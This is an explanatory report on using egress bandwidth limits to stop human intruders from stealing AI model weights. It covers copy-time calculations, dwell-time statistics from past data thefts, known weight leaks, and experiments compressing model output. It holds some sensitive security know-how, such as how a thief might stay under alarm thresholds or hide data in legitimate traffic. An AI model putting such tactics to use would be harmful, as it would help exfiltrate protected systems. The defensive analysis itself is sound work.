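# Egress Bandwidth Limits as Protection for AI Model Weights

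## How a limit on outgoing data protects model weights

An egress bandwidth limit, or egress limit, caps how fast data may leave a protected group of computers, or how much may leave in total. Many kinds of companies watch their outgoing traffic for signs of theft, but AI developers have a particular reason to cap it, because the files they most want to protect, their model weights, are so large that they take a long time to send through a slow connection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had put preliminary egress limits around the computers that hold its models. It is less clear whether a developer can make such a limit tight enough to matter while its staff, customers and AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor) keep sending data out.

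The thief in this section is a human intruder who has already beaten most of the defences and controls machines inside the protected network, including at least one that can read the model. Anthropic sorts the attacks it prepares for into six groups. Four are ways of getting in (through employees' devices, suppliers' software, the offices, or servers in the cloud), the fifth is turning limited access into wider access, and the sixth is exfiltration, or moving the stolen data out. An egress limit addresses only exfiltration.

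### What the thief is after

A large AI model is a neural network that computes its answers from the input using a very long list of numbers set during training. These numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines them as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model.

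Model weights are worth stealing because a thief can use the model without the developer's monitoring and without paying for the original training. A developer's safeguards mostly run on its own servers, where filters check requests and staff can close an account. Anthropic's main worry is that a thief who runs the model on outside machines escapes this monitoring altogether and can question the model for as long as they like. The thief can also retrain the model a little to remove its trained refusals, which Anthropic thinks is probably easy.

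The size of the file follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) if each parameter is stored at 16 bits, or 1 TB at 8 bits. Developers of closed models rarely publish these numbers, so the best check is a model with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K2, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released in July 2025. NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct* (2025) lists one trillion parameters for it, and *Kimi K2 Thinking* (Willison, 2025) gives its download size as 1.03 TB, a little over 8 bits per parameter. Only 32 billion of those parameters are active for any one token (the unit of text a model reads and writes, about four characters of English), but a thief would still need all of them because different tokens use different parts of the network.

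Storing weights at lower precision helps a thief by making the file smaller. Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's later version of the same model, also has a trillion parameters but stores most of them at 4 bits, and Willison found it to be 594 GB. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2, but *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives its file size as 1.56 TB, only about 50% larger than the original K2's. Weight files have grown much more slowly than parameter counts, and a thief who can run programs inside the protected network may shrink the file further before sending it.

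For closed models, there are only hints about the size of the weights. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". A reader commenting on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) started from Elon Musk's statement that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have three trillion parameters, which gives 1.5 to 3 TB, and guessed that current frontier models are 1 to 10 TB. Two terabytes is a reasonable round figure for calculations, though it is towards the low end of that range and so may slightly understate how long a theft would take.

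Model weights are far larger than most things spies steal. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from this difference in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He argues that slowing the connection can't stop the theft of a dissident's emails or a company's source code, because the files are tiny. A connection slow enough to take six months to send a 2 TB file would send a 1 GB code repository in a little over two hours. Stolen emails are also useful one at a time, whereas a tenth of a weight file is not a working model. In a later report, RAND researchers draw a similar contrast between weights and algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make training more efficient. They observe that developers can gather weights onto secured servers, but insights spread through code, documents and people's heads, and leak through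 conversations or a glimpse of a screen.

The advantage also disappears when the secret part of a model is small. Some organisations take a public model and train a private add-on for it, known as a LoRA, which may be only 10 to 200 megabytes. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that if a team's normal output is 1 GB a day and the egress limit matches it, an attacker could steal a 100-megabyte add-on in 2.4 hours.

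### Copy time

The protection that an egress limit gives is the time a thief needs to send out one full copy of the weights. Call this the copy time:

copy time = size ÷ (limit × share of the limit the thief can use)

A 2 TB file is 16 trillion bits, so a thief could copy it out in 1,600 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a single server in a data centre. The table gives the copy time at three limits, first if the thief uses all of the permitted traffic and then if the thief uses a tenth of it.

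| Egress limit | Data the limit lets out per day | Copy time for 2 TB, whole limit | Copy time for 2 TB, 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 108 TB | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.08 TB | 44 hours | 18.5 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 10.8 GB | 185 days | 5 years |

Copy time is proportional to file size, so the 1 TB version of the same model takes 93 days to copy at 1 Mbit/s instead of 185. Some writers state the limit per day, which makes the arithmetic easier. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, assumed that 1 GB a day could leave unchecked and that GPT-4's weights were 2 TB, and calculated that copying them would take 2,000 days.

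The share a thief can use is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, because the defender does not set it. A thief who used the whole limit would block all legitimate traffic, and people would notice. Greenblatt argues that a thief who wants to stay hidden can use only a small part. Sending large amounts of fake traffic for weeks is conspicuous. The thief could instead hide stolen bits in genuine answers to users, but users may notice if the answers get worse.

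The thief's share could exceed 10%, however, because the defender has to set the limit above average legitimate traffic to leave room for busy hours. Suppose the limit is 100 Mbit/s and legitimate work uses 60 on average. The thief can use the other 40 without delaying anyone's work, and the copy takes about four and a half days. Only someone watching the traffic itself would notice. The 10% figure therefore depends as much on monitoring as on bandwidth, and a cautious defender would plan for the column of the table in which the thief uses the whole limit.

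### Rates, budgets and alarms

A rate cap restricts how much data leaves per second or per day and renews indefinitely, so it can only delay a copy. At 1 Mbit/s, nearly 4 TB go out in a year, enough for almost two copies of a 2 TB file. A total budget is a fixed allowance for the whole period in which the weights need protecting. If the budget is smaller than the file, a thief who can send data only through the monitored cables can never copy all of it. In the strongest form of this idea, Greenblatt wondered whether everything a model's servers ever send out might total less than the weights themselves, though he was unsure that it would. A daily allowance falls between these two and lets the defender permit short bursts at high speed. With 100 GB a day, the example that Rinberg and colleagues use, a 2 TB file takes about 20 days to send, whether the thief sends each day's portion in a minute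 or over 24 hours.

How a limit is enforced matters as much as its value. A software limit is a setting in a firewall, a network switch or a cloud provider's control panel. An intruder who gains administrator rights may be able to raise it, cutting the time needed to copy the weights from months to minutes. A hardware limit is set by the maximum rate of a physical component, such as a cable or a converter, so an intruder cannot raise it with a stolen password. Greenblatt wanted the outgoing cables to be physically incapable of sending the weights quickly, so that copying would still be slow if the monitoring failed. He also proposed splitting the optical fibre so that several independent devices could count the same traffic. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that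 drafts security rules for AI laboratories defending against the most capable states, and calls for a physical bandwidth limitation that prevents theft of the weights "even if other security measures fail".

The drawback is that the defender cannot lift a hardware limit either. A laboratory would need another way to move a model to another building, and Thiergart and colleagues propose carrying the data on encrypted physical media. They concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

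An alarm warns staff when outgoing traffic looks unusual, but it doesn't stop the traffic. At 10 Gbit/s, they would have 27 minutes to see the warning, decide it was real and cut the connection. Rinberg and colleagues point out that being caught afterwards hardly matters to a thief who can take the whole model in one operation. A limit gives staff more time to respond to the alarm. The alarm also makes the limit more effective, because a thief who has to stay under the alarm's threshold can use less of the permitted traffic, which lowers the share in the formula. Anthropic describes a combination of this kind, in which a rate limit slows the transfer and security systems can block traffic whose volume looks suspicious.

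### What counts against the limit

Equipment counts the outgoing data at the boundary around the protected computers. Thiergart and colleagues draw this boundary tightly around what they call weight enclaves, isolated parts of the network that contain the only machines with direct access to the weights. Greenblatt imagined several boundaries, one inside another, with a limit at each crossing. An inner data centre holds the weights and generates the text, a middle one houses approved researchers and their computers, and an outer one deals with users.

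Data that stays inside the boundary does not count toward the limit. When a model writes ten drafts and keeps the best, the other nine can stay inside, as can most of its intermediate reasoning. A wider boundary reduces the traffic that has to cross it, because more of the work happens inside. But it also puts more people and machines on the same side as the weights, and an intruder might take over any of them. A developer has to weigh these two effects, and the SL5 draft favors a small enclave inside a larger protected network.

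The limit in the formula is the combined limit of all outgoing connections. A thief who controls machines on ten 100 Mbit/s connections can send data out at 1 Gbit/s, which is enough to steal 2 TB in under four and a half hours. Limits also add up across sites that each hold a copy of the weights, since an intruder who has broken into all of them can send a different piece from each.

Incoming data does not count toward the limit, because user prompts, software packages, documents and training data entering the boundary cannot carry weights out. This helps because language models take in far more data than they produce. Rinberg and colleagues estimated, from the usage of about twenty people working on AI safety, that the models sent out 5 GB a week and took in about twenty times as much. A developer could leave incoming data unrestricted and limit only outgoing data, and Greenblatt suggested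 making some cables one-way to do this. On an ordinary two-way connection, a computer downloading a file over the internet's usual protocols sends back short acknowledgements, which the defender has to count as outgoing data.

A limit on outgoing data does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so every serious version of the scheme includes guards and searches. It also does not stop an intruder from running the model on the developer's own machines. Greenblatt thought this was considerably less bad than losing the weights, but could still cause huge problems.

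### Low enough and high enough

The limit has to be low enough that nobody can finish a copy before the defenders find them, and high enough that legitimate work gets through. If the defenders need a certain number of days to discover an intruder and throw them out, the two demands together are:

legitimate traffic per day ≤ limit per day ≤ size ÷ (share × days needed)

If the left-hand figure is larger than the right-hand one, no limit will work. Suppose the defenders of the 2 TB file need 30 days. If the thief can use the whole limit, it can be no higher than 67 GB a day, or about 6 Mbit/s. If the thief can use only a tenth of it, the limit can be as high as roughly 670 GB a day.

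Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models produce about 1 TB of text a day. The estimate is rough because they scaled it up from the published traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and guessed that OpenAI handles about four times as much. They also estimate that a frontier model is about 1 TB in size, so an egress limit set at the level of ordinary customer traffic would delay a thief by about one day. Spreading the traffic over ten data centres, each with its own limit of 100 GB a day, would extend that to ten days for an intruder who had broken into only one of them.

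Along with customer traffic, the left-hand side of the inequality must include any text and code that the laboratory's own research agents need to send across the boundary. The right-hand side depends on how many days the defenders need, and the best evidence for that comes from past thefts.

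## Past data thefts and how long intruders went unnoticed

Security firms use the term dwell time for the period between an intruder's first break-in and the day someone notices. Most of the public evidence comes from espionage against companies and governments, in which thieves have sometimes stolen as much data as a large weight file holds.

### Thefts measured in terabytes

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) describes one of the largest data thefts that investigators have measured. Mandiant, an American firm that investigates hacks for companies, had traced break-ins at 141 organisations to one Chinese hacking group, which it concluded was almost certainly a unit of the Chinese army. The group took 6.5 TB of compressed data from one organisation over ten months, an average of about 21 GB a day, or 2 Mbit/s. At that rate, sending a 2 TB weight file would take 94 days.

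The hackers used an ordinary method. They emailed staff a malicious file, which installed a program that connected out to the group's servers. Firewalls are better at blocking incoming connections than outgoing ones. The hackers then packed the files they wanted into compressed archives, sent them out and deleted the archives. Mandiant could therefore seldom tell how much data had been taken, particularly as the victims' monitoring rarely recorded the theft. The 6.5 TB is only the largest volume Mandiant could measure. The group also did not work every day, so it probably sent data much faster than 2 Mbit/s when it was active.

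A more recent theft with links to a state was much slower. South Korea's police, prosecutors and intelligence service jointly concluded that the North Korean group Lazarus had probably stolen 1,014 GB from a court computer network, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers stole 1,014GB of data from South Korea*. Investigators could identify only 5,171 of the stolen files. Philippine News Agency's *SoKor* reports that the theft ran from January 2021 to February 2023, which makes the average about 1.3 GB a day, or 0.12 Mbit/s. The hackers' malware sent the data to eight servers, four of them inside South Korea, as TRT World reported. Each server received about 170 MB a day on average, an amount that is easy to overlook in a busy network's traffic. A device that added up everything leaving the network would still have counted the full terabyte.

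Some intruders stay for years and take little data each day. Fakti.bg's *Expert* (2026) reports that hackers had been inside the Bulgarian state administration's networks since 2021 and had taken at least 130 GB before they were discovered in June 2026. Security software detected them by flagging activity on an employee's account outside working hours, when the employee was not at work. The volume they took, which averaged about 70 MB a day, played no part in the discovery.

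At the other extreme, Goel (2026), in *China's supercomputing centre may have suffered major data breach*, relays a CNN report that a hacker took more than 10 petabytes (10,000 TB) from the National Supercomputing Centre in Tianjin in about six months, using many channels at once to avoid detection. Nobody has confirmed this, and whoever was offering the dataset for sale had an obvious motive to exaggerate its size. However, experts who looked at samples thought the attacker could have got in without much difficulty. If the volume is right, the average rate was about 5 Gbit/s, fast enough to send a 2 TB file in under an hour.

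| Theft | Volume | Duration | Average rate | Time to send 2 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest APT1 victim | 6.5 TB | 10 months | 2 Mbit/s | 94 days |
| South Korean courts | 1.014 TB | 25 months | 0.12 Mbit/s | 4 years |
| Bulgarian state networks | at least 0.13 TB | 5 years | 0.007 Mbit/s | 77 years |
| Tianjin (unconfirmed) | over 10,000 TB | 6 months | 5 Gbit/s | under an hour |

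A limit of 100 Mbit/s would probably have made no difference to any of the three confirmed thefts, all of which averaged 2 Mbit/s or less. A limit of 1 Mbit/s would have at least halved what the APT1 hackers took, but the hackers who stole from the South Korean courts would have needed only an eighth of that bandwidth. Unlike someone stealing model weights, they did not need a complete file. Only APT1's theft involved at least 2 TB.

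### Dwell time

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, so about half of the intruders went unnoticed for more than two weeks.

The median time that intruders went unnoticed has fallen sharply since Mandiant began reporting it. It was 416 days in 2011 and 24 days in the year to September 2020, according to a Mandiant announcement that the website Cybertzar reposted. *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* (Bruneau, 2016) gives 146 days for 2015. Google Cloud (2022) gives 21 days for October 2020 to the end of 2021, and Google Cloud (2024) gives 16 days for 2022 and 10 for 2023. The median then rose to 11 days in 2024 (Google Cloud, 2025) and 14 in 2025.

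Better detection explains only part of the long fall in the median time that intruders go unnoticed. Ransomware gangs, who lock a company's files and demand payment, have to announce themselves to get paid. In 44% of ransomware cases in 2025, the victim first learned of the break-in from the attackers. Google Cloud acknowledged that ransomware helps bring the median down. Someone stealing model weights has no reason to tell the victim, so the overall median is the wrong figure to use when planning defenses against weight theft.

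Spies go unnoticed for much longer. Mandiant found a median of 122 days for espionage cases in 2025. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who get hired as remote staff under false identities and so start with legitimate access. Mandiant thinks the number of such cases probably explains the recent rise in the overall median. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before.

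The longest stays in the 2025 data involved BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network. They install it on equipment such as VPN appliances, which often cannot run ordinary security software. These stays averaged 393 days, slightly longer than the APT1 hackers' average of 356 days more than a decade earlier. Although the headline figure has improved, the most patient intruders evidently still stay about as long.

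All of these numbers cover only intrusions that somebody found. An intrusion enters the statistics in the year it is discovered, so one that nobody has noticed is missing, however long it has lasted. The APT1 average also covers only the 91 victims for which Mandiant could see an end to the hackers' activity, and leaves out networks where they were still at work. Investigators may also date a break-in too late because its early traces are gone. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) points out that many companies delete their logs after 90 days, which leaves them unable to see how a year-long intrusion began.

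Quick catches are probably underrepresented too, because a company that catches an intruder within an hour is unlikely to hire Mandiant. The true median for spies is therefore not necessarily far above 122 days. But the missing cases at the long end matter more for an egress limit, since a single undetected intruder with enough time can take the whole model. Bloomberg's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) describes one such intruder, whom investigators suspected of working for the Russian state. The Record reported that some of the South Korean firms from which the North Korean group Andariel stole 1.2 TB did not know they had been attacked until the police told them.

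### Limits that would outlast a hidden intruder

The table below shows the highest workable limit for each of these dwell times, calculated with the earlier formula for a 2 TB file and a thief who starts copying on the day of the break-in.

| Days hidden | Basis | Highest limit if the thief uses all of it | Highest limit if the thief uses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Median, all cases in 2025 | 143 GB a day (13 Mbit/s) | 1.4 TB a day (132 Mbit/s) |
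| 122 | Median, espionage in 2025 | 16 GB a day (1.5 Mbit/s) | 164 GB a day (15 Mbit/s) |
| 393 | Average, BRICKSTORM cases | 5 GB a day (0.5 Mbit/s) | 51 GB a day (5 Mbit/s) |
| 1,764 | Longest APT1 access | 1.1 GB a day (0.1 Mbit/s) | 11 GB a day (1 Mbit/s) |

A limit of 10 Gbit/s would not stop any intruder in the table. At 100 Mbit/s, copying the weights takes slightly longer than the overall median stay if the thief uses only a tenth of the limit, but this limit is far too high to stop a typical spy. At 1 Mbit/s, copying takes longer than the median espionage intrusion even if the thief uses the whole limit, but an intruder who stays as long as the average BRICKSTORM case could take two full copies. Copying at this limit takes longer than the longest APT1 stay only if the thief can use no more than a tenth of it, and then by less than three months.

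These limits would be hard to meet while running an ordinary business. OpenAI's models write an estimated 1 TB of text a day, which would fit under only one of the eight limits in the table. That limit assumes that the intruder goes unnoticed for a typical length of time and can use only a tenth of the outgoing traffic. If the intruder could still use only a tenth but went unnoticed for the median time in espionage cases, the developer would have to cut its outgoing traffic to about a sixth of 1 TB a day to protect the weights.

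If the copy time equals the median dwell time for spies, about half of them would stay hidden long enough to finish. A developer who wants to stop nine out of ten needs a longer copy time, and how much longer depends on the long stays, which are the most poorly recorded.

The defender has some advantages. Dwell time includes the time an intruder needs to reach the weights after breaking in. Mandiant's red teams, who attack clients' networks with permission to test them, take five to seven days on average to reach their objectives, according to Google Cloud. A week is a small part of a 122-day stay, but half of a 14-day one. A larger advantage is that an egress limit forces the thief to behave differently from the intruders in the statistics. The APT1 hackers could go quiet for a while and come back for more. Someone copying weights through a 1 Mbit/s limit has to send data around the clock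 for six months, and every pause lengthens the job. If the defenders are watching the traffic closely, they will probably catch such a thief sooner than a spy who occasionally reads email. No public case involves a thief working against a tight limit, so it would take experiments to find out how much sooner.

### How weights have leaked

The best-known leaks of model weights did not involve slow copying from inside a developer's network. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Nobody has publicly established who did it. Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but did not report a break-in. By far the most likely explanation is that the files came from someone who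 had an approved copy or had obtained one by deception.

The four LLaMA models total about 235 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which would take 22 days to send at 1 Mbit/s. That limit would have delayed Meta's release to researchers without preventing the leak, because once an approved researcher had the files, any further copying took place on machines that Meta did not control.

The cause of the other well-known leak, in January 2024, is clearer. An anonymous account uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and shared with a few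 customers. The leaked files held a low-precision version of under 50 GB. Mensch also said the copy contained a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that can help a developer work out whose copy leaked but doesn't stop anyone from using the model.

In both cases the developer meant to send the weights out, so a limit at its boundary would have let the transfer through as legitimate traffic. A developer that gives weights to customers or partners depends on their security as well as its own.

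Outsiders have stolen weights directly from a developer at least once. NovelAI, a small company that sells AI story-writing and image generation, announced in October 2022 that someone had broken into its code repositories, and its image models soon appeared online. Each model file was a few gigabytes, small enough to send over a 1 Mbit/s connection in less than a day.

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights by late 2026. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a careful spy might still be undiscovered and a laboratory that discovers a theft may not disclose it. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to the newspaper's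 sources. OpenAI told its employees about the break-in in April 2023, but the public learned of it more than a year later.

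## The 2024 upload-limit proposal and tests of output compression

A developer with a 2 TB model needs an egress limit of about 16 GB a day for stealing the weights to take longer than a typical spying operation lasts, assuming the thief uses the entire limit. Large developers' models write far more text than that, so these developers could meet the limit only by sending much less data for the same work. In February 2024, Greenblatt argued in detail that this might be possible. He did not claim the idea as his own, and he said he had written the post in about four hours, after 30 to 50 hours of thinking and conversation, without review by security experts.

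### A model's lifetime output

The strongest version of Greenblatt's proposal is the total budget described earlier. It is workable if a model's servers send out no more data over the model's working life than the size of its weights. A thief on the network would then have to take over almost all of that traffic to get one copy.

Greenblatt expected so little output because a developer divides its computing power between training models and running them. If customers used the best model so heavily that it processed thousands of times as many tokens as it saw in training, the developer would gain more by using some of that computing power to train a better one. He therefore expected a top model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training. He combined this estimate with Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that a developer gets the most from a training budget by using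 about 20 training tokens per parameter.

A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens might process between 20 trillion and 2,000 trillion tokens in use. Most of these are prompt tokens, which are incoming and don't count toward the upload limit. If the model reads 20 tokens for each one it writes, roughly the ratio for the AI safety researchers mentioned earlier, it writes between 1 and 100 tokens per parameter. A token takes about 32 bits as plain text and a parameter about 8, so the model's lifetime output is between 4 and 400 times the size of its weights, and the argument fails without compression. Greenblatt thought a developer could plausibly compress the output to 0.1 bits per token, though he called himself radically uncertain. That would reduce the lifetime output to between 1% and 125% of the size of the weights.

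He tried the idea on GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. He took GPT-4's weights to be about 1 TB and assumed that each generation would have ten times as many parameters, which gave 100 TB for GPT-6. For the output he chose a deliberately huge amount, a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. This output would take up 10 TB at 0.1 bits per token, a tenth of the size of the weights, and 100 TB at 1 bit per token, the same size as the weights. He later added a second estimate, based on OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Assuming that GPT-4 wrote a tenth of them and that output would grow tenfold with each generation, he calculated that GPT-6 would generate 200 trillion tokens in six months.

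Greenblatt put the chance at about 25% that a developer could use egress limits, fairly cheaply, to make the weights impossible to steal except by physical means, such as carrying them out on a thumb drive. He gave about 60% to compressing outputs and restricting uploads being a useful layer of defence even without strong guarantees. The first estimate depends on strict physical security. He imagined a data centre with thick concrete walls, a metal cage to block radio signals and a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch each other.

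A smaller suggestion of Greenblatt's is to repeatedly shuffle the order of a network's neurons, which is very fast and does not change what the model computes. Someone stealing the file piece by piece over several weeks would then have pieces from different shuffles, and would have to work out how they fit together or send more data. The thief might also signal through the timing of messages, which a device that only counts bytes would miss. Greenblatt thought a developer could keep such leaks negligible, but perhaps only if the thief did not control the computers that operate the cable.

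The economic argument applies only to a developer's best model. Developers also train cheaper models on far more text than Chinchilla scaling recommends, so that they can run them at enormous volume. Greenblatt gave GPT-3.5 Turbo as an example. Such a model can produce far more data than its weights contain, and he was unsure how much it would matter if someone stole it.

### Token volumes since 2024

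Developers do not publish how many tokens their best model generates. The nearest public figures are Google's totals across many models. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. At the May 2026 rate, Google would process Greenblatt's 800 trillion tokens in about a week. But the total is a poor measure of egress because it includes prompts and covers models of all sizes. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objected that an earlier total mostly reflected computing effort, not real use.

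Traffic through Google's model APIs, which outside developers' software uses, is a better guide. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, put the figure at nearly 32 billion by October. That is 46 trillion tokens a day. If the models write one token for every 20 they read, they write about 2.2 trillion a day. At that rate they would reach the 800 trillion in a year, and in six months they would write 400 trillion, twice Greenblatt's second estimate. Since Google's figure covers all the models it sells this way, Greenblatt's guess about output looks reasonable for a single top model.

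His guess of 100 TB looks much too high. Outsiders guess that current frontier models are 1 to 10 TB. Developers now store weights at lower precision and have put much of their extra computing power into letting models reason at length before answering, which favours models that need less computing power to run. Long reasoning adds little to egress, since it can stay inside the boundary. Even so, the ratio of output to weights is probably ten times higher than he hoped, and perhaps a hundred times higher.

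Suppose the best model writes a tenth of those 400 trillion tokens, the share that Greenblatt assumed for GPT-4. To keep six months of its output below the size of a 2 TB file, the developer has to compress the text to an average of 0.4 bits per token. For a 10 TB file, 2 bits per token is enough. The experiments below achieved rates between these two, so whether a lifetime budget is feasible depends heavily on a file size that only the laboratories know.

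### Sending only the surprises

Greenblatt's main tool is a second, weaker model that the developer could bear to lose, such as an open model or an old one of its own. One copy runs next to the strong model, inside the boundary. Another runs in the outer data centre that deals with users. An answer then travels like this:

1. The outer data centre receives a question, gives it an ID number and passes it inside, at no cost to the egress limit.
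2. The strong model writes its answer.
3. The inner copy of the weak model goes through the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next.
4. A program turns the answer into a string of bits, using very few bits where the weak model gave the actual token a high probability and more where it did not. Only these bits and the ID cross the boundary.
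5. The outer copy of the weak model computes the same probabilities, and a matching program uses them to turn the bits back into the strong model's exact words.

Steps 4 and 5 use arithmetic coding, which represents a whole message as one number between 0 and 1. Suppose the strong model writes three tokens, "Paris has museums". The weak model gives "Paris" a probability of 75%, so the program assigns it the range from 0 to 0.75 and leaves the rest for other tokens. Next, "has" gets 50%, and the program assigns it the upper half of the current range, from 0.375 to 0.75. Finally, "museums" gets 25%, which narrows the range to its lowest quarter, from 0.375 to about 0.469. Any number in the final range identifies the message. The four bits 0110 are enough, because every binary fraction that starts with them lies between 0.375 and 0.4375. Sending the three tokens by their numbers in the vocabulary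 would take about 50 bits.

To decode the message, the outer program sees that 0.375 lies in the range for "Paris", then in the part of that range for "has", and so on. The cost of each token follows from its probability p:

bits = −log₂(p)

A token with a probability of 99% takes 0.014 bits to encode, one at 50% takes 1 bit, and one at 0.1% takes about 10 bits. To average 0.1 bits per token, the weak model would have to give the right token a geometric mean probability of about 93%.

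Some of the unpredictability is deliberate, because chatbots usually pick at random among the likely next tokens, and encoding those choices would also take bits. Greenblatt proposed that the outer data centre send in a random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, so that both sides know it. He was not sure which exact scheme would then work best. He also wanted to train the weak model to imitate the strong one, and the strong one to give shorter answers that the weak one predicts well, as long as they stay nearly as good. This resembles the training used for speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one draft its text.

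At such low rates, a packet's addressing information can take up more space than the data it carries. Ten tokens at 0.1 bits each total one bit, while the addressing information on an ordinary internet packet takes up at least 320 bits. To reduce this overhead, Greenblatt proposed bundling ten tokens from each of 128 conversations into one message under a short shared ID, and writing a new network protocol to replace the standard one.

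Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for the post's appendix. He trained a larger model from Pythia, a family of open research models, on a set of instructions and answers called Alpaca. He then trained a smaller Pythia model on the larger one's answers and measured how well it predicted new ones. By this measure, the answers would compress to less than 1 bit per token, and the figure fell as both models grew with the same size gap between them. Greenblatt doubted that it would fall below 0.1 bits per token without further measures. The test was easy because the larger model always chose its most likely token. The Pythia models are also far weaker than anything a thief would want today, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

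### Compressing chat, code and mathematics

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) ran much larger tests in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic. To test exact compression, the team took real conversations between people and chatbots from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M and sorted them into 50 topics. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the predicting model. For each of ten topics, they trained a LoRA add-on on conversations about that topic, then compressed others it had not seen.

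The tests measured size against a token code, in which each token is just its number in the vocabulary. Mistral-7B's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each number takes 15 bits. The unadapted model reduced the text to 0.18 of that size, or 5.6 times smaller. With the matching add-on, it reached 0.09, or 11 times smaller. The improvement was largest for code, from 0.28 to 0.10.

| Topic | gzip (ordinary compression) | Mistral-7B alone | With the wrong add-on (average) | With the matching add-on |
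|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten topics | 1.3 times smaller | 5.6 | 7.7 | 11 |
| Code and technical | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5 | 10 |
| Academic and education | 1.3 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 11 |
| General chat | 1.2 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Roleplay and fiction | 1.4 | 9.1 | 13 | 20 |

In practice the developer has to choose an add-on for each conversation. Rinberg and colleagues built a program that does this by comparing the user's question with examples from each topic. It picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but the text still came out 10 times smaller because a similar topic's add-on works nearly as well.

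With the matching add-ons, the text compressed to about 1.4 bits per token, which is more than Roger measured in 2024. The two results are compatible because Roger trained his small model to imitate the model whose text he was compressing, while the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many chatbots and the add-ons learned only topics. A developer that trained a small model on its own strong model's answers would probably get below 1.4 bits per token.

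Less formulaic text is harder to compress. On Wikipedia articles, the same method raised the compression ratio only from 5.7 to 6.8. This matters for a laboratory whose agents send out logs, tables of results and unusual code. The code in the chat collection is snippets that people asked a chatbot for, which are probably more predictable than a research codebase.

The team's other approach was to change the text. They had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, solve 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and compressed its solutions with the unadapted Mistral-7B. A normal solution compressed to 14 times smaller than its token code. Choosing the most compressible of ten solutions raised the ratio to 16. Asking Opus to rewrite its solution as succinctly as possible, while keeping enough to infer the answer, raised it to 26, and choosing the best of ten rewrites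 raised it to 29 (0.034 of the original size). The rewrites were about four times shorter than the normal solutions but only about half the size after compression, because the words Opus cut were predictable ones, such as "Step 1" and "Therefore", which already compressed well. Choosing solutions by how well they compressed did not noticeably reduce the share that were correct.

Checking only whether the final answer is correct is a weak test of a rewrite. Rinberg and colleagues did not measure whether people found the short versions as clear or as useful for learning. Rewriting also cannot help when the user needs the exact output, such as a program patch or a table of measurements.

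The table below applies these results to the rough estimate that OpenAI's models write 1 TB of plain text a day, assuming that the egress limit exactly matches the compressed traffic and that the thief uses the entire limit.

| How the text leaves | Bits per original token | Traffic per day | Copy time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 1 TB | 2 days |
| Mistral-7B alone | 2.7 | 84 GB | 24 days |
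| Mistral-7B with matching add-on | 1.4 | 43 GB | 47 days |
| Succinct rewriting (mathematics only) | 0.6 | 18 GB | 110 days |
| Greenblatt's hope | 0.1 | 3 GB | 640 days |

Lossless compression extends the time needed to copy the weights from two days to nearly seven weeks. That is much longer than the 14-day median stay for all intruders but far shorter than the 122-day median for spies. Rewriting would extend it to close to 122 days, but only if all the traffic compressed as well as competition mathematics. The tests did not cover images or video, and a model that produces them sends out far more data per answer than one that writes text.

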